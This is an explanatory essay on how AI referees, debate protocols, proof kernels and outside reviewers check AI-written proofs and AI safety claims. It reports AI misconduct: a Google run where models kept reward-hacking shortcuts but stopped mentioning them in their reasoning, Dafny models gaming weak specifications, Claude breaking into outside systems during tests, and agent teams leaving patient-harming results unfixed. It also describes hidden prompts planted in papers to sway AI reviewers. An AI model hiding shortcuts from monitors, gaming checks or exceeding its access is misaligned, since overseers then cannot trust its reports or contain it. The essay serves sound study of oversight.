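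| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General model, all 8 approve | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning, all 8 approve | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Model trained on worked examples, all 8 approve | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained models, all 16 approve | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained models, at least 14 of 16 approve | 17.0% | 59.4% |

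The team chose the fourth rule, which rejects four out of five correct proofs. That would be intolerable at a journal, but it does little harm in an automated search because the system keeps rejected proofs and can improve them. Accepting a wrong proof is worse because it ends the search. The 300 proofs included an unusual number of convincing ones, so these rates don't apply to everything the system wrote.

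Even the strictest rule accepted one incorrect proof. The proof relies on an invalid symmetry, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. Each of the three versions of the model gave it full marks all eight times, so no stricter vote among those 24 judgments could have caught it.

The IMO's official graders exposed another error. Both NVIDIA's own verifiers and the outside jury had estimated a score of about 32, two points too high, because they gave too much credit to the same two solutions. The discrepancy is small, but it matters because the jury had played no part in training the system or choosing its proofs. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot. Keeping an AI referee out of the training is a sensible precaution, but it helps less if that referee tends to miss the same errors as the one used in training.

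Other projects have used DeepSeek's idea of checking the criticisms as well as the verdict. *AdvancedMathBench* describes how Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the small model that had let through 251 invalid proofs, was trained further. The new reward depended on how well the model's analysis agreed with an expert's, and a proof then had to pass eight separate readings. This version did substantially better than GPT-5.5 on a combined measure of errors.

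The grader used in training also has to be cheap to run, because it reads an enormous number of attempts. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small prover, chose the relatively small GPT-OSS-20B as its grader because it performed about as well as the alternatives at much lower cost. The comparison used solutions graded by Gemini 3 Pro, so the prover learned from a grader chosen partly for its agreement with another model. This kind of test can't show how the grader will perform after the prover has spent thousands of training steps adapting to it.

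### Google's accidental experiment

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and people have used this working to catch models cheating. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers found that an ordinary language model was very effective at spotting cheating in a stronger model's written reasoning. What happens if training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning?

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report, describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

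| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, although someone counting only mentions would have concluded that the problem was going away. The number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Much of the 61 per cent fall in mentions may therefore reflect fewer words about each shortcut, although Google's measures may not be comparable enough for exact calculations.

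In a similar run that excluded the reasoning from the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

The experiment shows that a warning sign can become less informative once training penalises it. It did not involve proofs, and it doesn't show that penalising mistakes in a finished proof makes an author hide them. It also doesn't show that the model intended to conceal anything, since training can make some words rarer without any such intent. An AI referee that reads an author's working as well as the final proof may find candid remarks about doubtful steps, but these are useful only as long as nobody trains the author to leave them out. Likewise, if a referee reports fewer errors after the author has been trained, that is only weak evidence that there are fewer errors.

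### How a weak verifier can check a strong prover

A verifier can sometimes be less capable than the prover it checks. In computer science, an interactive proof lets a weak verifier test a much more powerful prover's claim by asking a series of questions.

Suppose a colour-blind person holds two socks, and someone else claims they are different colours. The holder puts the socks behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks whether they were swapped. The other person can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but otherwise can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right each time. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

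This bound, unlike a measured detection rate, applies to every possible prover, because it relies on coin tosses that no prover can predict, even after years of practice. A prover who tried the whole test 1,000 times would still have less than a one in 1,000 chance of passing it dishonestly.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs work for every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take astronomically long. But the claim has to be stated in exact mathematical form, and the prover may need an astronomical amount of computing to answer the verifier's questions.

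*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version for questions that people have to judge. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. In a proof of 1,024 steps, for example, the system disputing the proof could say which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has only one step to check. If both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle the same huge class of problems as in Shamir's theorem.

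The only experiment at that point was a basic one with images of handwritten digits. The paper also warned that training could be unsafe even if the debaters would eventually settle on playing honestly.

Perfect play was a demanding assumption, because an honest debater might need an exponential amount of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest debater can win with a feasible amount, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. The drawback is that the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, though the judge checks only a small part of it.

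### Errors that neither side can find

The critic in a debate has to know where the error is. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how a debater can win with a false argument whose flaw nobody can locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it came up in experiments with debates.

For example, a dishonest debater might argue that 8,051 is prime by claiming that it has no factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60 and none from 61 to 90. Together these claims would prove it, since a number is prime if it has no factor from 2 up to its square root, which here is about 90. But an opponent will soon find that the last claim is false, because 83 is a factor.

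Now suppose the number has 600 digits and the debater divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and finding them may be far beyond either side's ability. The honest opponent knows one of the 1,000 claims is false but has only a one in 1,000 chance of picking it. The judge can't take the opponent's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a number that is prime.

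Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the second debater has to do. The first debater, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims, and the second, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover can't find a mistake in the probabilities, the estimator wins.

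In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no factor, which is consistent with one range containing a factor. To show that a particular probability is wrong, the prover would have to know where the factor is, so the prover now has the impossible job.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- An honest prover with a stable argument made of claims it can solve will win against any estimator.
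- An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is obfuscated, with a comparable amount of computing.

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn its conclusion. The argument with 1,000 ranges is unstable, because lowering each probability from 100 to 99.9 per cent allows the number to have a factor. The prover would lose with this argument even if the number were prime, and would have to find a stable one. If none exists, the method rejects a true claim, which for a referee is a false alarm. The method accepts such errors to avoid approving wrong proofs.

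The guarantees also assume that the problem can be broken down repeatedly into smaller ones and that people judge the smallest ones correctly. Stability suits arguments based on many imprecise human judgements better than it suits mathematics, where one false step can ruin a proof with 1,000 steps. The July 2026 version of the paper also corrects an error in the main theorem. An earlier version defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who have since become co-authors found and fixed the mistake.

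### Training for proofs that are easy to check

Another approach is to train a prover to write arguments that a weaker reader can follow. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games in 2021, and Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied them to language models. They repeatedly trained three kinds of model:

- a small verifier that predicts whether a solution is correct;
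- a "helpful" prover that earns its reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts;
- a "sneaky" prover that earns its reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

The sneaky prover gives the verifier practice on errors chosen to get past it, which an ordinary set of wrong proofs doesn't provide. As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems.

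Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to check solutions under a time limit. As training progressed, people became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate on the sneaky prover's. Training a prover to convince a small verifier therefore also affected human accuracy, and whether it helped or hurt depended on whether the prover was rewarded for being right. Researchers can give that reward only if they know which solutions are correct. They can know this for exercises but not for open problems, where they may have only the verifier's assessment.

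Experimental results on debate are also mixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in earlier work, such as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), that debate leads to more accurate judgements on standard sets of questions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studies presentation and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Its instructions to the debating models fix the evidence and conclusion of each speech and vary only how the speech connects them.

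Even when the verdict is correct, the debater's choice of arguments may be a problem. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show mathematically that a debater can keep a good chance of winning while choosing among acceptable arguments for some other purpose. In their model, the debater uses this freedom to pass on information unrelated to the question. The total amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if each round conveys very little. This matters more to an editor who will also rely on the debate to understand a theorem than to one who only wants to know whether it is true.

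### Why a kernel is different

A kernel applies the same rules to every formal proof, regardless of how the author found it or how persuasive the accompanying prose is. A sound kernel never approves a wrong proof, no matter how many attempts the author makes. A developer can therefore train a prover on a sound kernel's verdicts without making them less reliable. If the kernel has a soundness bug, though, a long enough search might find it.

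The kernel still checks a proof only against the formal statement, and models can learn in training to exploit a weak statement. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language that automatically checks whether a program meets its formal specification. The verified reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent. But some specifications did not fully describe the task, and the models learned to write programs that the checker correctly found to meet those specifications but that were not the intended programs.

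A person should therefore settle the statement before training or searching begins, and the prover should have no way to change it. This is easy for a famous conjecture that already has a reviewed statement, but much harder for the thousands of exercises that a prover trains on, which perhaps nobody has read closely.

Developers can also use formal checking to improve AI readers. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains verifiers that read ordinary prose, using Lean to provide feedback on individual steps. This gives the verifier a source of truth other than another model's output. But the finished verifier is still a language model reading prose, so its error rate can change again once somebody trains an author on its verdicts.

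## Technical work that cannot be fully formalised

A kernel can check a whole theorem once somebody has written it as a formal statement. Claims about software, experiments and the behaviour of AI models are harder to formalise because they depend on machines, data and what a measurement means. AI referees can check some parts of these claims very well and other parts hardly at all.

### A claim about deception, taken apart

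Suppose a paper claims that a new training method reduces deception in a language model. The researchers ask the model 500 questions designed to draw out lies, both before and after the training. Another model, the grader, labels each answer honest or deceptive. It labels 60 answers (12 per cent) deceptive before the training and 20 (4 per cent) afterwards.

A proof assistant's kernel can check the statistics. If the training made no difference and the answers were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about three times in a million, a figure that follows from a theorem and some arithmetic. A proof assistant could also verify the program that counts the labels.

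Other researchers, or AI agents, can repeat the training from different random starting points, ask the questions again and see whether the number of labels falls each time.

The rest needs judgement. Let t be the true share of deceptive answers, d the grader's detection rate and f its false alarm rate. The paper reports

t·d + (1 − t)·f

If f is zero, the same fall from 12 to 4 per cent has at least two explanations:

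| | Truly deceptive (t) | Caught by the grader (d) | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| After, if the model lies less | 6.7% | 60% | 4% |
| After, if it lies as often but less obviously | 20% | 20% | 4% |

Re-running the experiment would give 4 per cent either way. When Google accidentally penalised written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts fell while signs of them rose, an effect rather like the one in the last row.

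To tell the explanations apart, somebody has to examine the mistakes the grader made before and after the training. They also have to decide whether the 500 questions resemble the situations people worry about, and whether the model answers differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

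### Verified software and lean-zip

Software is the closest of these fields to mathematics. A specification is a formal statement of what a program should do, and a kernel can check a proof that the program does it. A recent example is lean-zip, a compression library that does the same job as the C library zlib. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's core developers, built it with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in about 660 sessions between February and April 2026, according to the slides *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026).

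One of its main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

No set of tests could establish this for every possible input. Lean (2026) later presented a more general version, in which the user chooses the size limit. It also reported that the library had passed a test suite.

The tests are still useful, because this theorem alone leaves a lot out. A program that returned its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it without compressing anything. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, not damaged or malicious files from elsewhere.

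The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* first reported the bugs. Its author removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip, so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early, and told the agent to look for faults. The agent mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs, and also wrote 48 files by hand to imitate known attacks on zlib.

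It found two bugs, and a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger either. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archives. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip tried to set aside that much memory without checking whether the number was plausible. A tiny file with a recorded size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program. Nobody had proved any theorems about this part of the code.

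The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the support software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes of memory. On a 64-bit computer, sums that pass 2⁶⁴ − 1 start again from zero. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

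Neither bug contradicts anything Lean had proved, despite the post's title. The agent found no memory faults in the code written in Lean, which the post's author considers the more remarkable result. The post compares this with a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified compiler, in which researchers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation steps.

Still, somebody who heard only that lean-zip was "proved correct" would not have expected a 156-byte file to break it. Mathematicians have an advantage here. Once Gonthier had formalised the whole four-colour theorem, he no longer had to worry about his intermediate specifications, because one short final statement covered everything that mattered. A useful program has no such statement, because people want it to be correct, fast, secure and compatible with other programs, and the proofs do not reveal requirements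 that nobody wrote down.

### Counting errors in published papers

Experimental papers seldom have a specification, so an AI referee has to read the prose, formulas and tables. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from three leading venues for AI research (the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR). One run looked for mistakes, and a second checked each reported mistake and removed false alarms.

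The system reported at least one mistake in 99.2 per cent of papers, and an average of 4.66 per paper. More than half were in mathematics or formulas. Most were minor, but between 24 and 36 per cent of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that might affect how people interpret the results. In NeurIPS papers the average rose from 3.8 mistakes in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain the rise, because it also appeared when the system read only the first ten pages.

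People confirmed 83.2 per cent of the reports in the sample. That figure may be too high for the whole collection, because the sample came from 60 papers in which the system had already reported a potentially serious mistake, and the study's own authors judged it. To estimate the detection rate, they planted 90 errors in five of their own papers, and the system found 60 per cent of them. Taken at face value, these rates imply about 6.5 real mistakes per paper (4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.6). The true number could well be higher, since planted errors tend to be easier to find than natural ones.

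Bianchi and colleagues told the models to report only objective mistakes and not to comment on choices in experimental design. This makes the count of mistakes more trustworthy, but limits what we could conclude from a report that found none. The models might notice that 20 out of 500 questions is not 5 per cent, but they were told not to comment on whether those 500 questions were a sensible test of deception.

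In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) tested models on errors serious enough to make authors withdraw a paper from arXiv. They used 245 papers, about half of them in mathematics and most of the others in physics or computer science. Each model could report up to five problems, and its report counted only if two other models both judged that it included the problem the authors had admitted.

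| AI reader | Found, according to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Found, according to o3 | Found, according to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 80.4% | 50.2% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24.1% | 12.2% | 11.0% |

The models date from the first half of 2025, and current ones would surely do better. The disagreement between the judges is more interesting than the scores. Given the same reports and withdrawal notices, one judge credited o3 with finding four-fifths of the errors and the other with half. Zhang and Abernethy found that the Gemini judge had assumed an unnumbered faulty equation was "extremely likely" to be the equation 13 cited in the authors' notice. The judges also classed only 29.5 per cent of the problems o3 reported as real, though no expert checked that figure.

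The choice of papers matters even more for experimental work. Zhang and Abernethy left out papers whose errors a reader probably couldn't detect from the manuscript, such as a bug in the code, unreliable raw data or a mistake in an important reference. This was fair to the models, since nobody can find a bug in code they haven't seen. But an experimenter's worst mistakes are often of this kind, so the detection rate for all serious errors must be lower than the rate in the table.

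### What sways an AI reviewer

With no proof to check, a reviewer may rely on how convincing a paper sounds. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by changing one thing at a time in the reviews of 100 ICLR submissions. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 scored each paper from 0 to 10. The table shows how each change moved the average score.

| Change | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
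|---|---|---|
| Told that the authors work at a prestigious institution | +0.21 | +0.29 |
| Told that they work at a little-known one | −0.85 | −0.59 |
| Claims reworded more cautiously | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Claims reworded more boldly | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Authors reply confidently but give no evidence | +0.42 | +0.65 |

The model scored the same paper about one point lower when it was attributed to an obscure institution. Human referees are also less suspicious of known authors, so replacing the referees with a model would not remove this bias. A journal can reduce it by hiding the authors' names from the model.

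Wang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers penalise cautious language in particular. Their results support this for Gemini but not for GPT 5.1, which marked down bold wording almost as much as cautious wording. Perhaps GPT 5.1 was marking down rewritten text in general.

More worryingly, no score fell after an empty reply, and most rose (81 per cent according to the text, 89 per cent according to a caption). The experiment did not compare these with replies that contained good evidence, so it can't show whether the models distinguish the two. Even so, an editor who lets an author argue with an AI reviewer should probably keep the reviewer's original report. In 2025 people discovered that some authors had tried a cruder method, putting invisible text in their papers that instructed AI reviewers to write only positive reviews.

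These scores measure general quality, including novelty and importance, so they are not error rates. A model may give an invalid argument a higher score because the paper lists a famous institution, without rating any particular step differently.

### AI models checking AI research

AI companies already use models to check work on their own systems. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, much of which is about Claude. The company also relied on AI to search for cases in which its models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes these incidents.

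Anthropic believed that Claude might have had internet access in roughly 141,000 test transcripts. AI agents searched them, and the company identified three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed the gap only in August, while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in the missed transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

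Finding all four again is reassuring but not very strong evidence. A search that catches only 47 per cent of incidents would find all four about once in 20 attempts. The first time, the agents never looked at the transcript of the fourth incident, and the mistake surfaced because outsiders needed the data. Nothing in the account suggests that a model misread the incident.

Models can also be weak at deciding what to measure. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, it solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. Newer models may choose better, but a reviewer with this weakness would be least useful on the part of the deception claim that most needs review.

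A natural remedy is to have several agents criticise each other's work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* on software that affects safety. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

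The agents could not meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the average cost per patient was at least $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Srinivasan and colleagues compared the choices of a single agent with those of a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

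Teams of agents built less safe programs than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. The gap was not consistently larger for more capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

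Srinivasan and colleagues then tried having the programmers review each other's code, giving each programmer a separate reviewer, and sending everything to the manager. In some versions, they explicitly told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap. The table shows what did help on the sepsis task, averaged over the models.

| Change from the ordinary team | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
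|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 | 62% |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |

The last column covers whether agents tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it harms patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in ordinary teams did these things less often. Each kept to its own module, and some noticed a harmful result but ignored it or left it to another agent. The safety lead's job was to check the finished program, and it was allowed to change any file. The written specification worked differently, apparently by making agents more cautious in their own modules.

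Naming a lead was not enough on every model, and only the combination worked reliably on the sepsis task. On the news task, even the combination closed only part of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6, and the three behaviours explained much less. All the models came from Anthropic. The study also uses a single agent's choice as the standard, which is reasonable for asking what teams lose but doesn't show that the single agent chose well.

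The sepsis result suggests that when AI agents review research, one reviewer should re-run the whole analysis and check whether it supports the claim in the title. If one agent checks only the code, another only the statistics and a third only the references, all three may approve a paper whose conclusion doesn't follow.

### Whether checking is still easier than producing

In mathematics, a proof can take months to find and minutes to check, and something similar plausibly holds for other technical work. Anyone can run lean-zip on the 156-byte file and see it crash, however long that file took to find. A reader who is told which formula is wrong can usually confirm the error quickly. Reports are also cheap enough that an editor can request one and discard most of it. In Zhang and Abernethy's test, o3 cost about 6 cents per paper.

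This works because a good report of an error includes the evidence needed to check it, whereas approval of an experiment doesn't. A formal proof contains everything a kernel needs to check it, but a paper only describes what happened in a laboratory or on a computing cluster. A sceptic who wants to check a training run may have to pay for another one. Even a successful repeat confirms only the number and not the explanation for it, as with the two explanations of the 4 per cent.

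Feedback is also slow. Mathematicians often discover that a theorem is false when somebody uses it and deduces something absurd. The corresponding test of a method for reducing deception is to use it on a more capable model and see whether that model deceives people. The model may not exist for another year, its deception may go unnoticed, and by then people may have relied on the method for something important.

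People also disagree about what would count as the right answer. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She thinks companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. An AI referee trained on experts' verdicts would learn from experts who disagree. Debate between AI systems has the same problem, because somebody still has to judge the final, smallest disagreements.

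Finally, an error in an experiment can look like success. Lean stops at a missing step, as it did with Fukui's magic squares, and the author has to deal with it. But a grader that overlooks subtle lies lowers the measured deception rate, which is the result the authors hoped for. They have little reason to look for a fault, and an AI reader sees a tidy table with correct arithmetic.

AI review of experiments is still useful, but these objections mean that its criticisms are worth much more than its approval, and that the difference is larger than for proofs.

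### What METR could confirm about Anthropic's models

Human experts face the same obstacles. Anthropic's August risk report argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). The argument is a chain of numbered claims, rather like lemmas. One is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and another is that severe misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely.

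In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the process.

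Their best guess was that the risk had been low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

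So METR could judge whether the stated evidence supported the conclusion, much as a referee judges a proof, but it could not check the evidence itself. The conclusion it accepted also rests on an uncertain premise, because Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that its models have stronger covert abilities than the company believes.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company shared extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

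More access did not settle what the data meant. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders can read METR's main conclusions but can't repeat the reasoning behind them, whereas anyone with a large enough computer can recheck the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where they have to trust METR.
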